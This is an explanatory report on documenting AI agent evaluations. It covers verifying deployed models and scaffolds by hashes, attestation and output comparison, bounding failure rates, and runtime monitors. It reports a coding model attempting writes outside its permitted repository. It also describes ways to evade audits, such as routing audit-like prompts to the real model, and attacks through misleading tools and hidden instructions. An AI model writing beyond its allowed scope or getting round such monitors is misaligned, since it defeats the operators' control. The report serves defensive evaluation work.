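| Model | Model X, version of 1 December 2026, on the provider's own service; temperature 1.0; at most 32,000 output tokens per step |
| Scaffold | Version 4.2.1; system prompt 17; compaction at 150,000 tokens, with the safety instruction reinserted each time |
| Tools and permissions | File tools that resolve links and refuse outside paths; shell without a path check; no web search; no human approval |
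| Safeguards | Provider's standard classifiers on; no other monitoring |
| Budget | 200 steps per issue; 19 runs reached the limit |
| Environment | Copy of the repository on an isolated machine with four neighbouring folders; network closed, firewall log checked daily |
| Tasks | 300 issues, drawn at random from 1,140 that employees filed in two years; one run each; issue numbers attached |
| Scorer | Comparison of all outside files before and after each run, plus a log of every file write |
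| Excluded runs | 3 further runs lost to machine faults and repeated; no outside write before the fault |
| Evaluator | The company's engineers, who also built the scaffold; no outside review |
| Adverse evidence | Scaffold 4.1 made 1 outside write in 40 runs, through a symbolic link; fixed in 4.2 |
| Valid context | The same configuration on the live machine, for issues that employees file in this repository, with one agent at a time, if the assumptions below are true |
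| Not covered | Attacks hidden in issue texts; security of the repairs; other repositories |
| Void if | The model, scaffold, prompt, tools, permissions or safeguards change; the budget rises; the network opens; a second agent starts work; a program on the live machine begins to run files from the repository |
| Review if | Any run in use writes outside the repository |
| Dates | Tests 11–15 January 2027; expiry 15 April 2027 |

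The claim also depends on assumptions that differ in how well the company has checked them:

| Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|
| The log records every file write | Engineers planted 20 outside writes, and the log caught all of them |
| No program on the live machine runs files from the repository | Engineers inspected the machine on 15 January |
| New issues resemble the old ones | Engineers compared type and length over three months |
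| The provider keeps serving the same model version | Provider's statement |
| The model behaves in real use as it did in the test | Not checked |

Some entries prevent misreadings. The number of repaired issues shows that the agent was working. The four blocked attempts show that the model sometimes tried to write outside, so the clean result depends partly on the file tools. A single outside write during use would not refute a claim that the rate is below 1%, so it triggers a review rather than automatically voiding the record.

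Under Cho and Gupta's rule, the last assumption would keep the company from relying on this claim on the live machine. The company can look for evidence about that assumption by running some of the issues in a close copy of the machine. It can also knowingly accept the risk, but then the record should name the person who accepted it.

The company can also use the record to work out which tests to repeat after a change. If it replaces the model, the 300 runs no longer support the claim, because only the model's behaviour prevents outside writes through the shell. Separate tests of the file tools remain valid. If it raises the budget to 400 steps and the agent doesn't know its budget, the 281 runs that ended before the old limit would have been the same. The company could resume the other 19 from where they stopped.

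### Burden and secrecy

Evaluators would soon give up if they had to write all this by hand for every result, but much of it already exists in configuration files and logs. Batzner and colleagues provide converters that turn the logs of three widely used testing programs into their format. For the coding agent, software could supply the versions, settings, budget, task list and scores. The engineers would still have to write the claim, the assumptions and the valid context, which takes judgement. That effort makes sense for results that will inform a decision, but much less for every trial run during development.

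Every Eval Ever reduces the burden further by accepting incomplete records. This admits old results that a strict standard would exclude, but it also lets evaluators keep leaving out details. On average, only 23% of rows report the temperature when each of the 31 formats is weighted equally. A company buying an agent can be stricter than a public database because it can refuse results that lack the entries it needs.

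Secrecy is a harder problem. If evaluators publish their tasks, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, which would inflate later scores. Scaffolds are also commercial products, and Zhang and colleagues note that vendors compete on them. Staufer and colleagues suggest redaction, which at least shows readers that something is missing. An evaluator can also publish the number and type of tasks, store the exact list, and give the full record to a customer or auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

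These compromises work better for tasks than for scaffolds. A version number helps a customer check whether two scaffolds are the same, but it doesn't show how they differ. The customer needs to know, for example, whether the new scaffold still reinserts the safety instruction. The Harness Card is a reasonable compromise because it calls for a description of how the scaffold handles context, errors and permissions, but not for the code.

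### Low uptake

Earlier attempts at documentation give little reason for optimism about adoption. According to Reuel and colleagues, forms and checklists that people complete by hand have never become widespread. Their own format has a voluntary field where developers can state whether a model or benchmark is still current, but it was empty for every benchmark in the survey. This is weak evidence because the format was new, but it fits the earlier pattern of low adoption.

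Reuel and colleagues respond by automatically extracting what they can and displaying the gaps. This works only for published facts, so it misses assumptions that nobody wrote down, which are often the most important entries for transfer. Evaluators will probably write these down only if asked by someone with influence over them, such as a customer, a journal or a regulator.

### Records that look complete

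A complete record can also be false. In Irregular's hacking exercises, the prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but they did have it. An evaluator who copied that statement into a record's network field would have made a false entry. A measure of completeness would still have rated this record above one with the field left blank.

Reuel and colleagues themselves warn that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, although the score only counts fields with an entry. Evaluation Cards therefore give no grades and set no pass mark. This removes one temptation, but readers will still tend to trust a completed card more than a half-empty one.

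Accurate entries may not be enough either. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 public benchmarks and compared the results with the official records. On one benchmark, the same recipe had selected different test examples because the data-processing software had put the rows in a different order. On another, the official answers from the model Pythia were empty and scored zero, while the new run produced real answers. Both discrepancies could be found in the records only because they included individual examples and outputs. An average score and a list of settings would not have shown the cause.

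A record is more trustworthy if it gives the basis for each important entry, as the coding agent's list of assumptions does. "Network closed, firewall log checked daily" is harder to write carelessly than "no network access", and another person can ask for the log. Independence also helps, because, as Cho and Gupta warn, if one model writes a skill, derives its specification, invents the tests and judges the results, a single misunderstanding can affect every favourable result.

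None of this stops a determined developer from lying, but most of the failures described here were mistakes. A dated record is useful even when an entry is wrong, because it helps people find other results that depended on it. In Every Eval Ever, nobody can rewrite an accepted record. Contributors publish a correction or retraction instead, so anyone who relied on the original can see what changed.

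## Checking that the deployed configuration is the one that was tested

The company's evaluation record for its coding agent becomes void if the model, the scaffold, the prompt or a tool changes. The company has only the provider's statement to tell it which model version it is running. It can look up the version of its scaffold, but if the scaffold is a commercial product that updates automatically, that version may change by the next day.

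### How often deployed scaffolds change

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted the releases of five open-source coding scaffolds between March 2025 and February 2026. OpenCode averaged 18.0 a week, Codex 12.4, Gemini CLI 10.3, Qwen Code 10.0 and OpenHands CLI 1.5. Only OpenCode shipped more than two a day, the rate often quoted for popular scaffolds. The counts seem to include trial builds that most people never install. Qwen Code had 288 releases by this count but fewer than 50 stable ones, which is one or two a week.

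That is still fast for anyone who has to test an agent before using it. Many of these products install updates automatically or press users to accept them. Even in Liu and Han's controlled experiment, the Claude Code runs spanned releases 2.1.259 to 2.1.280.

To see how the updates affect results, Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive stable releases of Qwen Code on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. They hosted the model themselves, so it could not change. The pass rate averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend. Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones, an increase of 71%. One release came out a day after its predecessor and used 52% more tokens for the same pass rate. It had passed all the project's automated checks, which don't measure how much work the agent does.

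Any two releases may still differ, even though there is no trend. Pass rates ranged from 23% to 39%. Chance explains part of this range, because two runs of the same release disagreed on about 12% of tasks, and by a rough calculation the pass rates of 35 identical releases would still have spread over about 10 points. So some releases probably did differ, but 50 tasks are too few to tell which. The ten-minute limit per task may also have lowered the pass rates of newer releases, which called the model 18% more often than early ones. The company's agent could have the same problem if an update made it take more steps, because more of its attempts would reach the 200-step limit.

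### Altered models behind an unchanged name

A company that rents a model sends text to an endpoint, the address where the provider's servers take requests, and cannot see which model produces the replies. The provider may have quantized the model (stored its numbers with fewer digits to save money), trained it further, or made a mistake in the sampling settings.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checked 31 endpoints from nine companies serving four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could generate reference answers themselves. Eleven endpoints gave answers detectably different from the reference. Perplexity failed every test, and its answers for one Llama model were about as far from the reference as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. One of the three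 researchers co-founded Together AI, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

A different answer isn't necessarily worse. On a coding test, the size of the differences in text correlated only moderately with the size of the differences in accuracy.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent audit, covers the much less reputable market of shadow APIs. These resellers offer models such as GPT-5 without the developer's regional restrictions and don't document where the answers come from. The researchers found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers and tested eight models at three of them. In 11 of the 24 cases, a fingerprinting program identified a different model from the one on sale. At two of the resellers, "GPT-5" answered like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Such a match is evidence of substitution but doesn't prove it.

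The differences also affected safety scores. In one attack test, answers from Google's endpoint for Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90, while answers from resellers scored about 0.67. A researcher who tested the model through a reseller would have underestimated the risk of the model Google serves.

The first audit covered open-weight models served by hosting companies and the second covered resellers, so neither shows that developers alter the models at their own endpoints. But a customer who buys through an intermediary has reason to check.

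### What makers of agents disclose

A deployed agent can be compared with the tested one only if someone has published what was tested. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used general-purpose agents as of 31 December 2025. For 25 of them, the developer had published no results of internal safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about tests by outsiders. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a system card (a developer's report on how it tested a system) for the agent itself and not just for its model.

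The makers of 23 agents also keep the whole product closed, so customers can't read the scaffold's code. Twenty agents support the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting outside tools, so a customer or tool vendor can change the agent's capabilities after delivery. Staufer and colleagues relied on public sources, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. Large customers may learn more under contract, but most of these agents have no public safety result to transfer.

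### A manifest of hashes

The simplest check is to compare the deployed agent with a manifest, a list of everything that makes up the tested agent, with a hash of each item. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Changing a single character in the file gives a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. The company can hash its scaffold, prompt and tools on the day of the test, compute the hashes again before each run, and stop the agent if any hash differs.

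Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, builds this check into a digital certificate for agents. A person or organisation that the verifier already trusts signs the certificate, directly or through a chain of other signatures. It names the model's provider and version, and contains one hash for the full set of tools:

*H* = SHA-256(canonical({(name, version, code hash, permissions) for each tool}))

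SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and "canonical" means that the list is first put into a fixed order and format, so that the same tools always give the same hash. When the agent requests access to a protected resource, the verifier recomputes *H* from the tools the agent currently has. It grants access only if the result matches the value in the certificate, the signatures are valid, the agent's clearance is high enough and nobody has revoked the certificate. In one of Zhou's examples, an agent certified for writing and testing code acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its name and keys are still valid, but *H* has changed, so the verifier refuses access. The basic version of the check takes about 97 microseconds, which is negligible compared with a model call.

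This formula doesn't include the system prompt or the sampling settings. That may be acceptable for deciding what an agent is allowed to access, but not for carrying over a test result, because Gringras moved safety scores by many points with a few sentences in a prompt. The company should add both to its manifest, along with the step limit and the compaction rules.

A hash of a tool's source code covers what the tool does. But many tools run on somebody else's server, and their vendors don't show the code. For these, Zhou hashes the public description: the tool's name, its version, and the format of its inputs and outputs. Suppose the company's agent sends files to an outside service that checks them for security holes. If the vendor starts keeping copies of the files, or a thief replaces the program on the vendor's server, the description and its hash stay the same, so the check still passes.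 The experiments in *SINGED* showed that correct output would not reveal the change either.

The entry for a rented model has the same weakness. The provider supplies the name, such as "Model X, version of 1 December 2026", and can change the weights without changing the name. Run-time hashes are also unreliable if the agent's own scaffold computes them, because a tampered scaffold can report the old values.

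Even a trivial edit changes a manifest's hash, so correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt causes a mismatch just as deleting the safety instruction does. Someone then has to look at the change and decide what to test again, since the old result may still be valid. This soon becomes tiresome with one or two stable releases a week. A company can turn off automatic updates and install them in batches, but it then has to wait longer for security fixes.

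### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some processors can produce an attestation, a report of what they are running that the machine's owner can't forge. These processors contain a trusted execution environment, an area where a program runs shielded from the rest of the computer and from its administrator. Suppose the company rents its model from a provider that offers attestation.

When the provider starts the program that serves the model, the processor hashes the program before running it. The weights are usually too large to include in that hash, so the program hashes them as it loads them and adds the result to the report.

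The processor also signs the report, using a secret key that its manufacturer installed or certified. The report includes a random number that the company has just sent, so the provider cannot replay an old report.

The company, or software acting for it, verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public certificate, confirms the random number, and compares the hashes with those of the tested system. The comparison requires reference hashes from someone who ran the tests. An evaluator can supply them by running the evaluation inside a trusted execution environment, which produces a signed report linking the score to one test program and one set of weights. This doesn't require the developer to hand over the weights or the evaluator to reveal the questions.

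With hardware attestation, the company no longer has to take the provider's word for which weights were loaded. It does have to trust the chip's manufacturer and design, since a flaw in the chip or a leaked key would make false reports look genuine. Someone must also have read the measured program, because it could forward every request to a different model elsewhere. The attestation would still be valid, but the weights in the report would not be the ones that produced the answers.

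An attestation covers only what the processor measured. Zhou points out that an attested agent is still dangerous if it later acquires new tools, and so wants certificates for tools even where trusted hardware is available.

The provider also has to take part, and a customer can't force it to. Cryptographic proofs need the provider's cooperation too. They would let it prove each answer mathematically without a trusted chip, but they can be slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a model with 68 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a modern language model.

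### Comparing samples of answers

A customer can run the last kind of check without help. The customer collects answers to the same prompts from the tested model and the deployed endpoint, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

Single answers are no use for this, because a language model gives different answers to the same prompt anyway. Gao and colleagues therefore measure how similar the answers are within each set and between the sets. Their similarity *k* counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Leaving out a scaling factor, the distance between a reference model *P* and an endpoint *Q* is

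*D* = average *k*(*P*, *P*′) + average *k*(*Q*, *Q*′) − 2 × average *k*(*P*, *Q*)

where *P*′ and *Q*′ stand for second answers from the same source. If two answers from *P* agree at 12 positions on average, two from *Q* also agree at 12, and one from each agree at 12, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If answers from different sources agree at only 9 positions, it is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

A small distance can arise by chance. To find out how large a distance chance could produce, the tester pools all the answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates *D*. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the sources differ. With this threshold, the test raises a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing has changed.

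In the main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each the start of a Wikipedia paragraph, and about 10 answers of at most 50 tokens per prompt, or 250 from each source. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. The median power against quantized and watermarked versions of five models was 77.4%, but power was much lower for models stored at 16-bit precision, the mildest change they tried. Complete changes of model were easier to detect. Even when comparing plain text instead of tokens, which is harder, the test detected every swap except some within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%. Each audit of a commercial endpoint cost less than a dollar.

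Zhang and colleagues later tried the method on endpoints they set up themselves, so they knew which model was answering. It missed 18.67% of the substitutions and raised a false alarm for 4.67% of the endpoints with no substitution. The fingerprinting program, which sends specially chosen questions and looks for the closest match in a database of known models, missed 5% and raised false alarms for 3%. The researchers tried only three kinds of substitution, and a provider who knows about these tests could hide a substitution better, for instance by sending anything that looks like an audit prompt to the real model.

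Zhou proposes replaying recorded interactions instead. A verifier with a trusted copy of the model feeds it the recorded inputs and compares the outputs. If a substitute would give itself away in a share *ε* of replays, it passes *n* independent replays with probability (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. After *n* replays without a discrepancy, a verifier who accepts a 5% risk of error can conclude that

*ε* ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

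For 100 replays, this is about 3%. It is hard to decide what counts as a discrepancy, because even the genuine model may not produce exactly the same output each time. Zhou found that repeatability varied by a factor of 5.8 across nine models from seven providers. A less repeatable model needs a wider tolerance, which lets more substitute models pass.

If the model is closed, the company has no published weights from which to generate reference answers. It should instead save a few hundred answers from the same endpoint on the day of the evaluation, preferably to prompts from its agent's real work, and store them with the evaluation record. It can then compare new answers with the saved ones every week, but with a 5% threshold it should expect two or three false alarms a year. Gao and colleagues used a 1% threshold for their commercial audit.

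### A pass is not proof of sameness

Finding no difference does not show that the configurations are equivalent. An equivalence test would need a margin, which is hard to choose here because nobody can say how a distance between texts translates into a rate of unsafe actions.

Rare changes are especially hard to catch. Suppose an update makes the model behave differently on 1 in 1,000 inputs. A sample of 250 random inputs has a 78% chance of containing none of them, and even if it contained one, a single odd answer would hardly move the average. The company claims that fewer than 1% of runs write outside the repository, and a change of this size at each step could matter a great deal to that claim over 200 steps.

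A configuration can pass these checks and still perform much worse than the one that was tested. For the resellers' version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the fingerprint matched the right model at all three services, and the distribution test found no difference on a set of mathematics problems. But on a medical exam, the model scored 83.82% at Google's endpoint and about 37% at each of the resellers. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. Their distribution test did detect differences on two sets of harmful requests, so its result depended on the prompts. A customer should therefore draw the test's prompts from the kind of task that the evaluation covered.

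### Changes that escape the checks

The three methods rest on different kinds of evidence:

| | What a match shows | Whom the customer has to trust | What can change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest | The listed files and names are the same as in the test | Whoever computes the hashes, and the vendors of closed tools and rented models | Code behind a closed tool, weights behind a model's name, anything left off the list |
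| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip loaded the measured program and weights | The chip's manufacturer, and whoever inspected the program | Anything the program loads or contacts later |
| Comparison of answers | The sample contained no detectable difference | Whoever supplied the reference answers | Small or rare changes, changes since the last sample, everything outside the model |

Hashing, output comparison and attestation can support one another. A company that rents its model could hash its own scaffold and open-source tools, and each week compare the model's answers with those recorded during testing. If the provider offers attestation, the comparison becomes less important, though it can still reveal a fault that was already in the serving software when the chip measured it.

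All of these checks would still miss some of what shapes the agent's behaviour, such as its memory. If the coding agent keeps notes between issues, it might record that an engineer once allowed it to edit a neighbouring folder, and act on that note a month later. Zhou leaves memories and preferences out of the hash because every new note would otherwise invalidate the certificate. This makes sense for access control, but it means that an agent with a year of notes can have the same certificate as the one the evaluator tested with none. The company can avoid the problem by clearing the memory before each issue, or by testing the agent with a copy of the memory it has built up.

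Retrieved content and user data are harder to control because they don't exist yet when the company makes the manifest. The agent will read issue texts that employees haven't written yet and, if it has web access, pages that strangers can edit. A hash can pin the search tool but not its results. Vendors of remote tools can change both the program and the data behind it. The company can log what comes in, or save a copy of a reference document and let the agent read only that copy. Beyond this, it has to rely on tests with varied inputs and on limits on what the agent can do.

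### The same agent in a different use

Even if the deployed agent is identical to the tested one, the evaluation result depends on the environment the agent works in. Liu and Han closed the network after finding that agents had downloaded the published fixes. A manifest of the model and scaffold would have been the same before and after this change, but the pass rate meant something different. The company therefore also has to check, on the live machine, that the environment matches what its evaluation record assumes.

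The agent's use must also match what was tested. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a certificate that ties one version of an agent to its test evidence and to an "operational envelope". The envelope defines which actions the agent may take, in which subject areas, which safety properties and regulations it must respect, and how much it may do without human approval. The certificate gives no assurance outside the envelope. This is a useful addition to a list of hashes, which identifies the agent but does not record the jobs it was tested on.

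How well this check works depends on how precisely the envelope describes the jobs it covers. Tuan and Sanyal report that an agent screening new customers at a Vietnamese bank missed two matches on a United Nations sanctions list because a name-conversion rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names. Suppose a developer had tested such an agent only on names without accents. Every hash at the bank would match, and the test score would be correct for the names tested. If the envelope gave the subject area as "sanctions", as Tuan and Sanyal's example for a financial agent does, it would cover the bank's customers too. The bank would have needed a description of the names in the test to see that the result did not apply to its customers.

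## Testing a deployed configuration and bounding its failure rate

The company can avoid many transfer problems by testing the agent in the configuration it will deploy, on a close copy of the live machine and with issues from its own backlog. It then has to work out how much it can prove about the failure rate from a limited number of runs.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent writes outside its repository in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which the chance of *n* clean runs falls to 5%, as in Zhou's bound for replayed interactions:

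(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a configuration completes 300 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.99%. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit | Violations a day at that limit, with 10,000 runs a day |
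|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 2,590 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the clean runs can't show this. To bound its daily failures at the same number, a company that runs its agent 10,000 times a day needs a much larger test than one that runs it ten times a day.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the formula to a rule that lets an agent act without supervision after ten approved actions in a row. Ten approvals are consistent with a failure rate as high as 25.9%. The approvals also partly reflect the reviewer, who may have stopped the bad actions, so the failure rate without a reviewer could be higher.

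A test can also support a limit on the failure rate if some runs fail, but it needs more runs. For a limit of 5% with 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026) requires 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail. For the company's limit of 1% with 95% confidence, the same method requires 299, 473 and 628 runs. The company has to choose one of these plans before it starts. If it instead extends the test after each failure until the limit drops below 1%, it gives itself several chances to pass.

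### When the limit holds

The formula assumes independent runs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that pages from one bank statement are not independent trials. Repeated runs on one issue are not independent either. If the company's 300 runs were five attempts at each of 60 issues, and the issue alone decided whether the agent broke the rule, it would have only 60 independent trials and the limit would be 4.9%.

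The issues must also be a random sample of those the agent will meet, and the limit must be calculated only from runs of the kind it describes. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that its earlier version got the second part wrong when testing how often a checker accepts defective work. That version divided by all 271 test items, although only 209 were defective, and so reported a limit of 1.4% instead of 1.8%. Similarly, if 40 of the company's 300 issues involve symbolic links, only those 40 count toward the limit for issues with links, which is 7.2%.

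Engineers should choose the agent's settings using issues outside the test set. If they try five scaffold versions on the 300 test issues and report the best score, that score is partly luck. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying agents in companies, avoids this by fixing every threshold on development cases before the agent attempts 375 separate qualification cases.

The 1.0% limit on outside writes assumes that the scorer, here the company's log, catches every violation. The log caught all 20 planted outside writes, but by the same formula it could still miss up to 14% of such writes. Allowing for uncertainty in both the agent's violation rate and the log's miss rate, with a 2.5% risk of error for each, raises the limit to about 1.5%. The company could easily lower it again by planting more writes and running more issues.

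The limit also assumes that nobody is searching for the agent's weak points. If the agent fails on 1% of ordinary issues, an attacker who can file issues may find one that makes it fail, then file that issue every day.

### LLMCert-T: a bound with misleading tools

One way to include an opponent is to simulate one. LLMCert-T, the method in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025), does this for agents that pick tools from an open registry, a catalogue where anyone can publish a tool.

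Each trial starts with a user's request, such as booking a meeting room, and 300 ordinary tools. A search program shortlists ten tools and a language model picks one. A second language model then plays a dishonest publisher. In each of ten rounds, it adds five misleading tools adapted to the agent's last choice, replacing those from the round before. The trial counts as a success only if the agent makes an acceptable choice in every round.

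Before any additions, the four models tested picked a suitable tool 71% to 77% of the time. These are the results of 1,000 trials for each kind of misleading tool, with Llama 3.1 8B making the choice:

| What the added tools do | 95% upper limit on success |
|---|---|
| Look more official or up to date than a suitable tool | 20% |
| Crowd out the suitable tool with near-copies | 20% |
| Ask for administrator rights | 65% |
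| Carry warnings that make the model refuse | 73% |
| Do a related but different job | 75% |

The stricter rule explains part of the drop to 20%, since one bad choice in ten fails the whole trial. But with tools that look official, the limit is already 50% after a single round, and in the last row, where the rule is just as strict, the limit stays at 75%.

These are upper limits on success, so they certify a weakness. An upper limit of 20% shows that the agent usually fails under these conditions, but one of 99% would not show that it usually succeeds. A company that wants to certify safety needs a lower limit, which it can get from the same kind of trial. With 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, the lower limit would be 99.7%. But the reliability of a lower limit depends on the strength of the simulated opponent, because a weak opponent makes the agent look safer. When the opponent ignored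 the agent's previous choices, the upper limit for official-looking tools was 37% instead of 20%.

A language model judged the choices, and people agreed with its judgment on 186 of the 200 that they checked. Correcting for the choices it wrongly accepted would lower the two limits, both 20%, to 18% and 15%.

### When to certify again

The LLMCert-T certificate applies to one fixed pool of tools. When Yeon and colleagues added 1,000 harmless tools to a pool of 300, the limits fell slightly, from 19% to 17% and from 22% to 19%. Other changes to the pool could matter more. A full run takes about three and a half hours on four graphics processors, which is too long to repeat for every new tool.

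The proposed audit therefore has two stages. After each change to the pool, a lightweight check runs only the search program on a fixed set of requests and measures how much the shortlists have changed and how often a suitable tool has dropped out. If the change exceeds a threshold, the full certification runs again.

Yeon and colleagues leave the threshold to the user and do not report how often the check misses a harmful change. The check also doesn't run the model that chooses from the shortlist. If a publisher added "[official]" to the description of a tool already on the shortlist, the shortlist might stay the same while the model's choice could change. Even when the researchers forced a suitable tool onto every shortlist, the upper limit on success was only 43%. A better check would also compare hashes of the tool descriptions and have the model choose tools for a sample of requests.

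The coding agent needs a similar check for its model. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives an illustrative case in which a provider silently updates a model and an agent's accuracy at sorting support tickets falls from 93% to 71%. On a fixed set of 50 tickets, the agent would get about 36 right instead of 46, so a short daily test would usually detect the drop. Detecting a drop from 93% to 91% would require a much larger test.

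### Testing after a change: a worked example

Suppose the company wants to install a new release of its scaffold. It decides beforehand that a change of up to 5 percentage points in the repair rate, in either direction, doesn't matter.

The engineers first measure the noise by running the old release twice on 100 issues, and the outcome changes on 14 of them. From this they calculate that an equivalence test needs about 600 issues to have a 90% chance of success if the releases are equally good. With 300 issues, the chance would be about 50%.

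They then run both releases on the same 600 issues, which gives pairs of results:

| | New release repairs it | New release fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old release repairs it | 370 | 46 |
| Old release fails | 40 | 144 |

The new release repairs 410 issues and the old one 416, a difference of −1.0 point. Only the 86 issues with different outcomes contribute to it. With *b* = 46 and *c* = 40, the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the result, is

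√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(86 − 36/600) / 600 = 1.5 points

The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side, from −3.5 to +1.5 points. It fits inside the 5-point margin, so the company can treat the repair rates as equivalent. The two releases produce different results on 14.3% of issues, about as often as two runs of the old release do. If the engineers had given each release different issues, they would have needed about three times as many runs for the same precision, because some sets of issues are harder than others.

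This calculation relies on a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when the two versions differ on few outcomes. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) gives an exact lower limit on the gain by separately bounding how often the versions disagree and how often the new one wins when they do.

An equivalent repair rate doesn't show that the new release is equally safe. If none of its 600 runs writes outside the repository, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of runs that do is 0.5%. The 300 clean runs of the old release don't count towards this limit.

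### Agents that keep changing

A company that installs a release every week repeats this test many times. Suppose 20 releases in a row each lower the repair rate by the full 5 points. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes can reach 64%. Checking the results after every run and stopping when they look good also makes it more likely that a bad release passes by luck.

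Anytime-valid methods allow such checks. Imagine that the company bets against the claim "at least 1% of runs write outside". It starts with 1 euro, multiplies its money by 1.008 after each clean run, and multiplies it by 0.2 after each violation. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average factor is

0.99 × 1.008 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.99992

The company therefore loses a little money on average, and more if the rate is higher. The chance that it ever reaches 20 euros is then at most 1 in 20. So it can reject the claim with 95% confidence as soon as it reaches 20 euros.

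With no violations, this takes 376 runs, compared with 299 for the fixed test. Each violation adds about 200 runs. In exchange for the extra runs, the company can look at the results whenever it likes and continue after a violation. It must start again with 1 euro when the model or scaffold changes.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) applies such methods to an agent that edits its own scaffold while the model stays fixed. For each proposed edit, the old and new versions attempt the same tasks. The system accepts the edit only if an anytime-valid lower bound on the improvement, minus a deduction for how far the edit shifts the results, exceeds a set tolerance.

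To cover an unlimited number of edits, the system divides a total error budget *δ* into ever smaller parts. The part for confirmation number *k* is

*δₖ* = *δ* / (3.39 × *k* × ln²(*k* + 1))

With a total budget of 5%, the first edit gets 3.1%, the second 0.6% and the tenth 0.03%. These shares never add up to more than 5%, but later edits need much stronger evidence.

The method worked less well in practice. A round of this test took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 for the rest of the system, so Sengupta switched it off in the full system. When the test ran alone on 52 software tasks, it accepted no edits, so the agent had effectively the same configuration as the control. The agent solved 36 tasks and the control solved 29. This 7-task gap is noise, and it is larger than the full system's 5-task gain over the control, which also comes from single runs.

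Sengupta also calls it an open conjecture that the guarantees hold when an agent's changes affect the tasks and evaluations used to judge it. A company that tests each release on issues its agent can't influence avoids much of this difficulty.

### Rules that run with the agent

Tests before deployment estimate how often the agent will break a rule, while a runtime monitor checks whether the agent follows the rule during every run. Xiao and colleagues built a monitor called ContrAgent, which applies assume-guarantee contracts to an agent's tool calls. A rule can depend on order, counts and amounts, for example "no refund before approval, and none above 42 dollars". ContrAgent checks each call before it runs and can block it.

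During an unfinished run, a contract has one of three verdicts:

- FAIL: the agent has broken its guarantee, and nothing it does later can repair this.
- IDLE: an assumption about the environment has permanently failed, so the guarantee no longer applies.
- ACTIVE: neither has happened so far.

If the coding agent writes outside its repository, the verdict is immediately FAIL. If a rule requires it to run the tests after its last edit, the verdict stays ACTIVE until the run ends, because the agent can still run them. The verdict becomes FAIL only if the run ends and the agent hasn't run the tests since its last edit.

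Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks in seven fields, such as banking and hotels. Some tasks were allowed by the written procedure and others were forbidden. These are the averages with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Protection | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
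| Second model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. ContrAgent's enforcement carried over to another model, as expected, since its rules don't depend on the model. But the benchmark supplied a complete procedure that software could translate into rules, and few companies have such a procedure for everything that matters.

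The results were weaker against hidden instructions. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on GPT-4o that hid harmful instructions in an email or web page. ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.7% to 11.1% with almost no loss of useful work, but it took its list of legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's task data, which a company wouldn't have. Across 22 models, 82% of the attacks it missed involved no harmful tool call, for example because the agent gave the attacker's answer in its reply. A version with rules learned from the attacks let 0.79% through, but it was tested on those same attacks, so the figure is weak evidence of how it would handle new ones.

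*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) reports a similar limit for file operations. A program with machine-checked rules blocked 67% of planted unsafe actions and no harmless ones, while a simple list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The program still missed its 95% target because its rules left out some dangerous cases, and a proof that software follows its rules doesn't show that the rules are complete.

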